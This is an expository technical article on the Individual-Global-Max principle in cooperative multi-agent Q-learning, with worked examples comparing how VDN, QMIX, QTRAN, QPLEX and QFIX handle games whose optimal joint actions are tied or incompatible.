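# Limits of the Individual-Global-Max principle in cooperative multi-agent Q-learning when optimal joint actions are not unique

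## Cooperative Q-learning and tasks with several best joint actions

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots, vehicles or game characters, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. One widely used family of methods learns a value for each combination of the agents' actions and splits that value into separate scores for each agent, so that each can later act alone. The Individual-Global-Max (IGM) principle makes this split useful by requiring that, when every agent takes its own highest-scoring action, the resulting combination is a best one for the team. This requirement is clear when only one combination is best, but much less clear when several are equally good and mixing actions from different ones can fail. For example, when two people meet at a narrow door, either can wait while the other goes through, but if each follows a different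 solution, they both wait or both get stuck.

### One reward for the whole team

The standard model, described in Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, which the agents may see only in part. All agents act at once, and their joint action, meaning one action for each agent, determines the probabilities of the next state and the single reward that the team receives. Each agent then gets its own observation and chooses its next action using only its history, the record of what it has seen and done. The agents aim to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

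The joint value, $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, is the return the team can expect if it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in situation $\mathbf{h}$ (the histories of all agents together) and acts well afterwards. Q-learning estimates such values from experience. Suppose for the moment that a single controller sees everything and chooses for everyone. After each step it has a reward $r$ and a new situation $\mathbf{h}'$, and from these it forms a target:

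$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}')$$

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best joint action available next. The controller moves its old estimate a little way towards this target. With an old estimate of 4, a reward of 1, a best next value of 5 and γ = 0.9, the target is 5.5. A learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap, so the new estimate is 4.15. When a neural network replaces the table, training reduces the squared difference between estimate and target, and an older copy of the network provides the best next value. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) gives the team version of this rule.

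An agent that always took its greedy action, the one with the highest current score, might never discover a better one. Agents therefore usually use epsilon-greedy exploration, acting at random with a small probability ε and greedily otherwise. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the probability that at least one of n agents explores as $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For seven agents and ε = 0.1 this is 52 per cent, so the shared reward reflects at least one agent's random move on more than half of all steps.

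### Why the joint value has to come apart

With n agents and k actions each, there are $k^n$ joint actions. Matignon and colleagues consider seven agents with six actions each. If each agent stores values for only its own actions, the team needs 42 entries per state, while a table of joint actions needs $6^7$, or 279,936. A neural network can avoid storing each entry separately, but the maximum in the target is still taken over all joint actions. A full table would also be of little use when the agents act unless they could communicate quickly and reliably, because the joint value depends on every agent's history and each agent has only its own.

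The opposite extreme is to let every agent run Q-learning on its own actions and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This needs only the 42 entries. But because the teammates are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, and the convergence guarantee of single-agent Q-learning no longer holds.

Centralised training with decentralised execution is the middle course, and by Amato's account by far the most popular one. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions and often the true state as well. Afterwards each agent keeps only a function of its own history. In the value-based version, agent i has a local utility $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, a score for each of its own actions, and a mixer f combines the scores of the chosen actions into the joint value:

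$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = f\bigl(Q_1(h_1,a_1), \dots, Q_n(h_n,a_n)\bigr)$$

The mixer may be a plain sum or a neural network. Training compares $Q_{tot}$ with the target and passes the error back through the mixer to the local utilities. After training, the mixer is discarded and only the utilities are kept. Amato, writing about the plain sum, points out that each $Q_i$ is "technically a utility and not a value function". It only has to rank the right action highest and need not predict any return.

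### What the equals sign means when there are ties

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, put that requirement into the form the field still uses. The local utilities satisfy IGM for a joint value in situation $\mathbf{h}$ if

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \begin{pmatrix} \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1) \\ \vdots \\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) \end{pmatrix}$$

where "argmax" stands for the action, or actions, at which a function is highest. In words: the agents' separate best choices, put together, are the team's best choice. Execution then needs no communication, since each agent looks up its own maximum. Training becomes cheaper as well, because seven searches over six actions replace one search over 279,936 joint actions.

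In general, however, an argmax is a set. If every maximum is unique, both sides of the formula are a single list of actions and the equals sign has its ordinary meaning. With ties, the left side is a set of lists and the right side is a list of sets, and the definition doesn't specify how to compare them. It could mean that the best joint actions are exactly the combinations of the agents' best actions. It could also mean only that every such combination is a best joint action, while allowing others. Programmers often get a third version by default, because a typical argmax routine returns only one index.

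Usage in the literature varies accordingly. Son and colleagues refer to "the optimal local action", as though each agent had just one. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) state the condition for "any optimal joint action" and infer that independent local choices yield all optimal joint actions, a much stronger requirement. The formula itself, however, still appears in essentially its 2019 form in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) and *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026).

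*Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes a single best joint action in one of its theorems, on the grounds that exact ties are rare in stochastic environments or with function approximation, and that an arbitrarily small perturbation can break them. This is fair for learned values, since two outputs of a neural network are almost never exactly equal. But a tie can also belong to the task. If two agents are interchangeable, swapping their roles leaves the expected return unchanged, so the true joint value has a tie however noisy its estimates are. Breaking the tie with a tiny perturbation doesn't help much either, because the second-best joint action is still almost as good as the best, and an accurate joint value must be nearly equal at both. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Why do policy gradient methods work so well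 in cooperative MARL?*, instead call tasks with several kinds of good strategy "common in real-world applications", though neither paper supports its claim about frequency with a count.

### The XOR game and its relatives

The smallest example is the XOR game from Fu and colleagues. Two agents play a single round in which they observe nothing and each choose one of two actions. The team gets a reward of 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match.

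| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | 1 | 0 |

Because the game has only one round, the payoff table also gives the true joint values. If action 1 is "wait" and action 2 is "go", the table describes the narrow door example.

The optimal set contains all joint actions that reach the maximum joint value, which here are (1, 2) and (2, 1). An agent has no reason to prefer either of its own two actions, since each earns 0.5 on average if the partner picks at random and 1 if the partner picks the other action. If both agents choose independently by coin toss, the team earns nothing half of the time.

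Separate agents can act optimally if, for example, agent 1 always takes action 1 and agent 2 always takes action 2. This agrees with Amato's general statement that every Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimal joint policy. However, the team has no reason to choose this assignment over the reverse, in which agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1, and an accurate joint value function assigns both the same value. Fu and colleagues proved that methods obeying IGM, as they interpret it, cannot represent this function.

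The permutation game extends the same idea to $n$ agents with $n$ actions each, and gives a reward of 1 only if all the agents choose different actions. Of the $n^n$ joint actions, $n!$ are optimal. The number of tied optima grows quickly with $n$, but their share of all joint actions falls from 50 per cent with two agents to 22 per cent with three and 9 per cent with four (24 of 256).

Fu and colleagues also built a multi-step version, a grid game called Bridge. Two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow bridge, and each must reach the other's starting point. At every step, each agent incurs a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. The agents cannot share a cell or swap places in one step, so one has to step aside while the other crosses, and by symmetry it does not matter which.

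Something similar can arise in engineering. Bhustali and colleagues trained agents to inspect and repair systems of four deteriorating components, small enough to allow a near-optimal central plan for comparison. When the system needed all four components, the decentralised methods fell short of that plan by 0.3 per cent on average. When any one working component was enough, the shortfall was 10.3 per cent. With this kind of redundancy, the agents have to settle who does the repair, and if the components are similar, several answers are about equally good. But the components in the study were not identical and the agents had incomplete information, so the figure measures the effect of decentralisation as a whole, and ties or near-ties can account for only part of it.

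Having several optimal joint actions is not harmful in itself. Matignon and colleagues show this with the penalty game, in which two agents choose among actions a, b and c. The pairs (a, a) and (c, c) give a reward of 10, while (a, c) and (c, a) give an adjustable reward k. At k = 10 all four pairs are optimal, so each agent can pick a or c without knowing the other's choice. At any lower k, a and c are still each agent's good actions, but (a, c) and (c, a) are no longer optimal. Matignon and colleagues call optima incompatible when one agent lowers the return by switching to its part of another optimum, and they call the resulting difficulty the Pareto-selection problem.

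### A lone optimum among penalties

Researchers have a separate name, relative overgeneralisation, for a problem that looks similar from a distance. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with the Climb Game:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
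| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The single best joint action is (A, A). Early in training, however, each agent's partner acts roughly at random, so agent 1 receives on average −6.3 with A, −5.7 with B and 1.7 with C. For agent 2 the averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore drift to C. From there agent 1 gains by moving to B (6 instead of 5), and agent 2 then gains by doing the same (7 instead of 6). They stop at (B, B) because if either agent switched to A alone, the team would receive −30.

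If both agents knew the payoff table, they could solve the Climb Game, since each could work out that A is its part of the only optimum. In the XOR game, they would still have no basis for choosing an action. As Palmer and colleagues note, an optimistic learner, which scores each action by the best reward it has ever brought, can solve the Climb Game when rewards are not random. In the XOR game, that learner gives both actions a score of 1 and so has no reason to prefer either. Distributed Q-learning, an early optimistic algorithm, therefore needed an additional rule, which Amato describes: each agent also stores the action that last raised its estimate, so that one successful round leaves the agents with compatible choices. This method is guaranteed to work only in deterministic tasks where every agent sees the full state.

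Changes in terminology have helped blur the distinction. According to Matignon and colleagues, Fulda and Ventura introduced the term "shadowed equilibrium" in 2007 for the Pareto-selection problem, but Matignon's group and later authors use it for optima like (A, A) in the Climb Game. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates Pareto-selection, which it also calls miscoordination, from relative overgeneralisation. A single game can have both tied optima and heavy penalties. One of the survey's examples has two equally good joint actions and a penalty of 2 for mixing them.

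Son and colleagues demonstrated QTRAN on a game where the reward is 8 for one joint action, −12 if only one agent plays its part in that action, and 0 otherwise. QTRAN found the optimal joint action, but two earlier methods, VDN and QMIX, did not. Because the game has only one optimal joint action, a method can solve it and still fail on the XOR game.

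## How the main methods build a joint value from local ones

VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX and QFIX differ in how they get from the agents' local utilities to a joint value, and therefore in which joint values they can express. The game on which QTRAN succeeded and the two older methods failed makes the differences easy to see:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
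| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The only optimal joint action is (A, A). Because the game lasts one round, training amounts to fitting this table. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses such a fit as a sum of squared errors, weighted by how often the agents choose each joint action. Son and colleagues had both agents act at random for all 20,000 training steps, so every cell counted about equally and a lack of exploration could not explain a failure.

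### VDN: a plain sum

Value decomposition networks, or VDN, add up the local utilities:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (VDN, 2017) proposed summing the agents' local values after poor results with fully separate learners and with a single centralised one. Researchers had factored value functions long before, but by Amato's account VDN began the trend of doing so with deep networks. The loss applies only to the sum, so it stays the same if one agent's values all rise by 5 and another's all fall by 5.

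*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) includes a short proof that greedy local choices maximise the sum of local values. Switching every agent in any joint action to its greedy action lowers no term in the sum, so it can't lower the total.

However, a sum cannot represent interaction between agents. The difference that agent 1 makes by playing A instead of B is $Q_1(A) - Q_1(B)$, whatever agent 2 does. In the game above, switching from B to A raises the payoff by 20 if agent 2 plays A and lowers it by 12 otherwise, but VDN has to use one number for both cases. The least-squares fit gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. This is −6.2 for (A, A), −4.9 where exactly one agent plays A, and −3.6 everywhere else, so A looks like the worst action for both agents. Wang, Ren and colleagues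 (2020) reran the game in *QPLEX*, and VDN learned the same −6.2 and −4.9. In Son and colleagues' own run, the learned values were less regular, but agent 1 preferred C and agent 2 preferred B, so the team earned 0.

VDN can also lead to the wrong choice in a game without penalties, even when it ranks the actions in the final step correctly. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-step example. Agent 1 first decides which of two games the team will play. In the first game, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the second, the team gets 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. B is the better action in the second game whatever the partner does, and VDN learned that. But it valued the best joint action there at 6.51 instead of 8, which is less than 7, so agent 1 chose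 the first game. Q-learning uses the best value at each step to evaluate earlier decisions, so that value has to be accurate even when the ranking is correct.

### QMIX: a mixer that never decreases

QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues proposed, replaces the sum with a neural network and imposes a single condition on it. If one agent's utility rises while the others stay fixed, the joint value must not fall:

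$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

The argument for VDN carries over. Replacing each agent's action with its greedy one never lowers an input to the mixer, so the output cannot go down. However, the condition allows the mixer to be flat in places, where a lower utility gives the same joint value, so other joint actions may be equally good. The condition therefore guarantees only the inclusion reading of IGM. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* states the principle in this form.

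To enforce the condition, Rashid and colleagues keep every weight in the mixing network non-negative. Separate small networks, called hypernetworks, take the true state of the environment as input and produce these weights, applying an absolute value as the last step. The biases (the constants that the mixer adds at each layer) also depend on the state but may be negative. Because QMIX feeds the state through the hypernetworks, the state can raise or lower the joint value freely. If it went into the mixer alongside the utilities, the non-negative weights would needlessly restrict its influence too. A wide enough mixer of this kind can approximate any function that never decreases in its inputs.

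On the two-step example, QMIX correctly learned the values 0, 1, 1 and 8, and the team earned 8. Rashid and colleagues also generated random one-round games for two to four agents, in which the best payoff was always 10. QMIX estimated that maximum much more accurately than VDN did. They also compared methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. QMIX had the highest average win rate, ahead of VDN, independent Q-learning and a policy-gradient method called COMA.

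A mixer whose output never decreases as an agent's utility rises can make that agent's action matter more or less depending on what the partner does, but it can't turn a better action into a worse one. In Son and colleagues' game, agent 1 does better with A than with B when agent 2 plays A, which requires $Q_1(A) > Q_1(B)$. When agent 2 plays B, agent 1 does better with B, which requires $Q_1(B) > Q_1(A)$, so no utilities can satisfy both conditions.

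Such a reversal is sometimes harmless. Rashid and colleagues describe a game with a reward of 2 for (A, A), 8 for (B, B) and 1 for the other two joint actions. QMIX's best possible fit assigns 8 to (B, B) and 1.33, the average of the three lower rewards, to the other joint actions. The team therefore still plays (B, B), and QMIX's estimate of the maximum is correct. QMIX did much worse in Son and colleagues' game. It learned values of about −8.1 for the five cells where at least one agent plays A, close to their true average of −8, and about 0 for the other four. Its greedy joint action was (B, C), which has a reward of 0.

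QMIX could have fitted the payoffs in this experiment better and also acted optimally. A table with −8 in five cells and 0 in four has a total squared error of 320. A non-decreasing mixer can also express a table with 8 at (A, A) and −6 in the other eight cells, which has an error of 288 and makes (A, A) the greedy choice. Training ended at the worse fit in both Son and colleagues' run and Wang and colleagues'. For QMIX, then, the experiment did not quite compare "only the expressive power of the methods", as Son and colleagues concluded from the fact that exploration was complete. Some later work, including *Beyond Monotonicity*, drops the constraint on the mixer altogether.

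### QTRAN: a free joint value tied to a sum

QTRAN separates the two jobs that the joint value does in VDN and QMIX. A network of its own, $Q_{jt}$, estimates the return of each joint action without any condition on its form. The agents still choose their actions by local utilities, and the sum of these utilities only has to peak in the right place. A third network supplies a correction $V_{jt}(\mathbf{h})$, one number per situation. With $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ for the joint action made up of the agents' greedy actions, Son and colleagues require

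$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) - Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + V_{jt}(\mathbf{h}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So the corrected sum must equal the free joint value at the greedy joint action and must not fall below it anywhere else. It follows that $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is a best joint action:

$$Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, \bar{a}_i) + V_{jt}(\mathbf{h}) \;\ge\; \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V_{jt}(\mathbf{h}) \;\ge\; Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

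The first step uses the equality, the second holds because each $\bar{a}_i$ maximises its own utility, and the third uses the inequality. Son and colleagues formally define $V_{jt}$ as the maximum of $Q_{jt}$, minus the sum of the utilities at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. Under that definition, the equality alone would be enough, since it holds exactly when $Q_{jt}$ reaches its maximum at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. But finding the maximum over all joint actions takes too much computation, so $V_{jt}$ is learned in training, and the inequality is then necessary.

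Son and colleagues also argue for the converse. If some utilities satisfy IGM for a joint value, multiplying them by a small enough positive number flattens their sum enough for both conditions to hold. Their proof assumes that every other joint action is strictly worse than $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, so it applies when the optimum is unique. Baisero, Bhati and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this shows only that a suitable rescaling exists. Utilities can satisfy IGM but be too steep to satisfy the inequality, so the conditions are sufficient for IGM but not necessary.

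In the 3-by-3 game, where the agents have nothing to observe, the correction is zero. QTRAN learned utilities of 3.84, −2.06 and −2.25 for agent 1's actions and 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29 for agent 2's. At (A, A) they sum to 8.00, as the equality requires. At (A, B) they sum to 6.13, but the true value is −12. The inequality allows an overestimate of any size, as long as the sum is still highest at (A, A). The free network, by contrast, learned the payoffs almost exactly.

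| | Both play A | One plays A | Neither plays A | Greedy joint action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 | (A, A) | 8 |
| VDN | −5.4 | −4.7 to −3.9 | −3.6 to −3.0 | (C, B) | 0 |
| QMIX | −8.1 | −8.1 | 0.0 | (B, C) | 0 |
| QTRAN, sum of utilities | 8.0 | 1.9 to 6.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 | (A, A) | 8 |
| QTRAN, free joint value | 8.0 | −12.0 | 0.0 | (A, A) | 8 |

QTRAN also found the optimum in all of 310 random 3-by-3 games with payoffs between 0 and 1, while VDN and QMIX missed it in more than half of the games whose payoffs no non-decreasing mixer could reproduce. VDN and QMIX differed in only 19 games, and QMIX did better in 14 of them. Son and colleagues explain QTRAN's perfect score by saying that matrix games always satisfy IGM. That is true of these games because random payoffs almost never tie, and a table with a single best cell always satisfies IGM. Each agent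 can be given a utility of 1 for its action in that cell and 0 for its other actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses such utilities for a two-by-two game that no non-decreasing mixer can reproduce. VDN's fit to that game is wrong by 8 in every cell, however much data it gets.

QTRAN is less reliable in larger tasks because training encourages the two conditions without enforcing them. One term of the loss fits $Q_{jt}$ to the usual Q-learning target, a second penalises any gap at the greedy joint action, and a third penalises sampled joint actions for which the inequality fails. If the penalties stay above zero, the greedy joint action may not maximise $Q_{jt}$, and QTRAN uses the value of that greedy action in its next targets.

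QTRAN's experimental results are mixed. Son and colleagues tested it on a hunting game in which predators earn 1 for catching prey together and pay a penalty when one of them catches it alone. QTRAN's lead over VDN and QMIX grew with the penalty, but with four predators and the largest penalty, the basic version never reached a positive reward in ten million steps. Son and colleagues thought the inequality was too loose and proposed a stricter variant, QTRAN-alt, which fixes the other agents' actions and requires the gap to be exactly zero for at least one of the remaining agent's actions. QTRAN-alt scored better in that setting, but when Rashid and colleagues tried both versions on SMAC, the basic one was slightly better and more stable. It still failed to reach a good win rate in one of three scenarios, and in another it took far longer than VDN and QMIX to do so, barely beating independent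 Q-learning. Wang and colleagues also found QTRAN the weakest of the methods they ran on 17 StarCraft scenarios. They attribute this to exploration, which relies on the agents' greedy choices to collect useful experience, because those choices are poor while the penalties are still large.

### QPLEX: weights that depend on the whole joint action

QPLEX, from Wang and colleagues, makes the network's structure guarantee the agreement that QTRAN only encourages. It works with advantages. Agent i's advantage $A_i$ is the utility of an action minus the agent's highest utility, so it is zero for greedy actions and negative for all others. Leaving out an additional rescaling of the utilities, the joint value is

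$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = V_{tot}(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) > 0$$

where $V_{tot}$ does not depend on the actions. If all agents act greedily, every term of the sum is zero and the joint value equals $V_{tot}$. If any agent deviates, at least one term is negative and the joint value is lower. This holds whatever the weights are, even before training has begun.

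If all the weights were 1, the advantages would add up, as in VDN. QPLEX can represent more than VDN because each $\lambda_i$ can depend on the actions of all agents. In the 3-by-3 game, let $V_{tot}$ be 8, and give both agents an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. The joint action (A, B) is 20 below the maximum, so agent 2's weight there must be 20. With both weights fixed at 20, (B, B) would be 40 below the maximum, but it is only 8 below. QPLEX can represent this by giving each agent a weight of 4 for that joint action. In Wang and colleagues' run, QPLEX reproduced every payoff to within 0.2 and chose (A, A).

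A harder version of the game raises the payoffs of (B, B) and (C, C) from 0 to 6, which makes avoiding A more attractive. QPLEX and QTRAN still found the optimum, as did WQMIX, a variant of QMIX that gives better joint actions more weight in the fit. VDN and QMIX did not. On the 17 StarCraft scenarios, QPLEX's average win rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than any other method's, and it was clearly behind in only two.

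Wang and colleagues proved that QPLEX, with large enough networks, can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. Their proof relies on a set of constraints on advantages that they treat as equivalent to IGM. Baisero and colleagues found a case with two tied optima that satisfies these constraints but violates IGM, though the error does not affect the QPLEX network itself.

### QFIX: one weight is enough

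QPLEX's weights contain some slack. For (B, B) in the example, 1 and 7 would do as well as 4 and 4, because only the weighted total matters. Baisero and colleagues therefore replaced the separate weights with a single one:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, f(A_1, \dots, A_n) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) > 0$$

Here f is any function of the local advantages that is zero when all of them are zero and negative otherwise, such as their sum. The term b equals the maximum joint value and does not depend on the actions.

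Baisero and colleagues call a class of functions IGM-complete if it contains all functions that satisfy IGM and no others. The easy half of their proof that the formula achieves this is that every function of this form satisfies IGM. If all agents act greedily, f is zero and the joint value is b. If any agent deviates, f is negative and w is positive, so the joint value is below b.

For the other half, take any joint value and utilities that satisfy IGM, and set b to the maximum joint value. Whenever some agent deviates from its greedy actions, f is negative, and by IGM so is the joint advantage (the joint value minus its maximum). Dividing the joint advantage by f therefore gives a positive number, which can serve as w. When all agents act greedily, both quantities are zero and w can be anything. This choice of b and w reproduces the given joint value exactly. In the 3-by-3 game, with the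 same advantages as before and f as their sum, b is 8. The weight w is 20 where one agent deviates (−20 divided by −1) and 4 where both do (−8 divided by −2).

The formula also gives a recipe for extending an existing method. QFIX takes VDN or QMIX, computes that method's joint advantage, multiplies it by a learned w and adds a learned b. Baisero and colleagues got better results from an equivalent form, Q+FIX, which keeps the original joint value and adds a correction to it:

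$$Q_{+FIX} = Q_{old} + w\,A_{old} + b, \qquad w > -1$$

Blocking the gradient that would otherwise reach the agents' networks through the advantage in the correction also helped, and QPLEX does the same. Baisero and colleagues write that nobody fully understands why this works. They suspect that without it, a weight near −1 would nearly eliminate the part of the gradient that depends on the action, and a very large weight would make that part overwhelm the rest.

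They tested three versions: Q+FIX-sum builds on VDN, Q+FIX-mono builds on QMIX, and Q+FIX-lin has a separate weight for each agent, as in QPLEX. The first benchmark was SMACv2, a revision of SMAC with randomly drawn unit types. They ran each method five times on each of nine scenarios, which combined three StarCraft races with teams of 5, 10 and 20. All three versions improved on the methods they started from and finished slightly ahead of QPLEX on average. QPLEX did very well in some scenarios but was unstable in two. When runs were paired at random, only Q+FIX-sum was significantly more likely than not to beat each of the other methods.

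Q+FIX-sum and Q+FIX-lin also had the smallest learned mixers. VDN's sum has no parameters at all. For the Protoss race, the numbers of parameters in the others were:

| Mixer | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |
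| Q+FIX-lin | 21,000 | 51,000 | 140,000 |

Q+FIX-mono is necessarily larger than the QMIX mixer inside it, so its gains might have come from size alone. Baisero and colleagues checked this by training a QMIX with a mixer several times larger and a Q+FIX-mono with a much smaller one. Neither change affected performance much, so size is unlikely to explain the gains.

The comparison with QPLEX depends on the measure, so it is less settled than the averages suggest. QPLEX had a higher final return than QMIX, which in turn beat VDN, but QPLEX won the smallest share of battles of the three. Baisero and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to SMACv2's reward, which does not perfectly match the goal of winning. The Q+FIX versions did well on both measures.

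The second benchmark was Overcooked, a game in which agents prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. Over five kitchen layouts and 20 runs each, the Q+FIX versions matched or exceeded the average return of VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning, with the largest gains in the two hardest layouts. This time Q+FIX-mono was the strongest version, even though QMIX itself sometimes did worse than VDN. QPLEX was not part of this comparison because the software lacked an implementation and adding one would have exceeded the budget. The kitchens are also a mild test of coordination because, according to Baisero and colleagues, agents can complete the tasks while acting fairly independently.

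### What IGM-completeness promises

An IGM-complete mixer can represent any joint value function that satisfies IGM, which removes one source of error but leaves others. Baisero and colleagues write that IGM "does not by itself provide optimality or convergence guarantees". It only makes the agents' greedy choices consistent with the learned joint value. An untrained QPLEX network already has this property, although its values are meaningless. Solving a Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which rules out an efficient algorithm for the general case, and Baisero and colleagues regard all of these methods, complete or not, as heuristics.

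A method that is IGM-complete in theory may also lose that property when implemented. In the SMACv2 experiments, the networks for w and b received the game state but not the agents' histories, in line with common practice. Baisero and colleagues note that this version satisfies IGM but is not IGM-complete, and that the same is true of the QPLEX implementation they compared it with. The SMACv2 results are therefore evidence that a more flexible mixer helps, but they don't test completeness. A smaller gap between theory and implementation is that the weights required by both methods' proofs can jump abruptly from one input to the next. The best-known theorems about what neural networks can approximate assume continuous functions, so they do not apply. Baisero and colleagues use a weaker theorem instead and see no practical limitation in this.

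No mixer can remove the limit set by partial observation. Suppose only agent 2 can see whether a light is red or green, and only agent 1 can press the button of the matching colour. The best joint action depends on the light, but agent 1's utility depends only on its own history, so the buttons are ranked the same way in both cases. The true joint value then violates IGM even if each situation has a single best joint action. Rashid and colleagues describe the same difficulty for QMIX.

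The class depends on how one reads IGM. Baisero and colleagues use the equality reading, which requires the set of optimal joint actions to equal the set of all combinations of greedy actions. The second half of their proof relies on this reading. If a joint action outside the set of greedy combinations were optimal, its joint advantage would be zero while f was negative. The weight w would then have to be zero, but the formula requires it to be positive.

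## When tied optima can and cannot be represented

In the XOR game, where two agents must choose different actions, no local utilities satisfy the equality reading of IGM. The game does satisfy a weaker reading, however, and some methods that cannot represent its values exactly can approximate them arbitrarily closely.

### The proof for the XOR game

Fu and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method that satisfies IGM has learned the payoffs exactly, so that $Q_{tot}(1,2) = Q_{tot}(2,1) = 1$ and $Q_{tot}(1,1) = Q_{tot}(2,2) = 0$. Then either at least one agent scores its two actions differently, or each agent scores its two actions equally.

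Suppose agent 1 scores action 1 above action 2. Action 1 is then its only greedy action, so IGM requires agent 1 to take action 1 in every best joint action. Agent 1 takes action 2 in (2, 1), so $Q_{tot}(2,1)$ would have to be below 1. This contradicts the assumption, because (2, 1) is also a best joint action. The same argument works for the opposite preference and for agent 2.

If both agents are indifferent, every action is greedy. IGM then requires all four joint actions to have the maximum value, although two of them are worth 0. We can also show that VDN and QMIX fail here without using IGM. Their mixers receive information about the actions only through the utilities, which are the same for all four joint actions, so they must assign all four the same value.

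Fu and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whether or not the agents share one utility network, because the proof doesn't depend on how an agent computes its utilities. Sharing does affect how the agents play. If both use the same network and nothing distinguishes them, they have the same utilities, so any strict preference leads them to choose the same action and earn 0.

### When a tie does no harm

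The proof depends less on the number of optima than on how they fit together. Writing $G_i$ for the set of agent i's greedy actions, the equality reading requires

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_n$$

where × means that every combination counts. The optimal set therefore has to be a product set, one that results from giving each agent a list of actions and allowing all combinations. In a one-round game this is also sufficient. Each agent can have a utility of 1 for the actions on its list and 0 for the others, and the greedy combinations are then exactly the optima.

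A single best joint action is always a product set, with one action on each agent's list. The four tied optima in Matignon and colleagues' penalty game at k = 10 also form a product set, with a and c on both agents' lists.

A set of optima is a product set exactly when, for any two of them, replacing any one agent's action in the first with its action in the second gives an optimal joint action. Matignon and colleagues call optima that fail this test incompatible.

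A game with two agents and two actions each has 15 possible sets of optimal joint actions, nine of which are product sets. Two of the other six are the XOR pattern and its mirror image, in which matching actions are optimal. The remaining four have three optimal joint actions each. The narrow door game would have this form if the two people lost only when both went at once. No product set in a two-by-two game has three members, so this game violates the equality reading as well, but it poses no coordination problem because both people can wait.

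The permutation game, in which n agents succeed only if they all choose different actions, is hard in both respects. Suppose the agents' greedy actions never combine into a failure, but agent 1 has two greedy actions, x and y. When agent 1 plays x in a greedy combination, the n agents are using all n actions, so some other agent plays y. If agent 1 switches to y, the two agents clash, even though every agent is still playing a greedy action. Avoiding such failures therefore requires each agent to have only one greedy action.

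Under the equality reading, therefore, if all failures have joint values below the maximum, at most one of the n! optima can have the maximum value. With four agents, the other 23 optima must have lower values, even though they yield the same reward.

### Three readings of one equation

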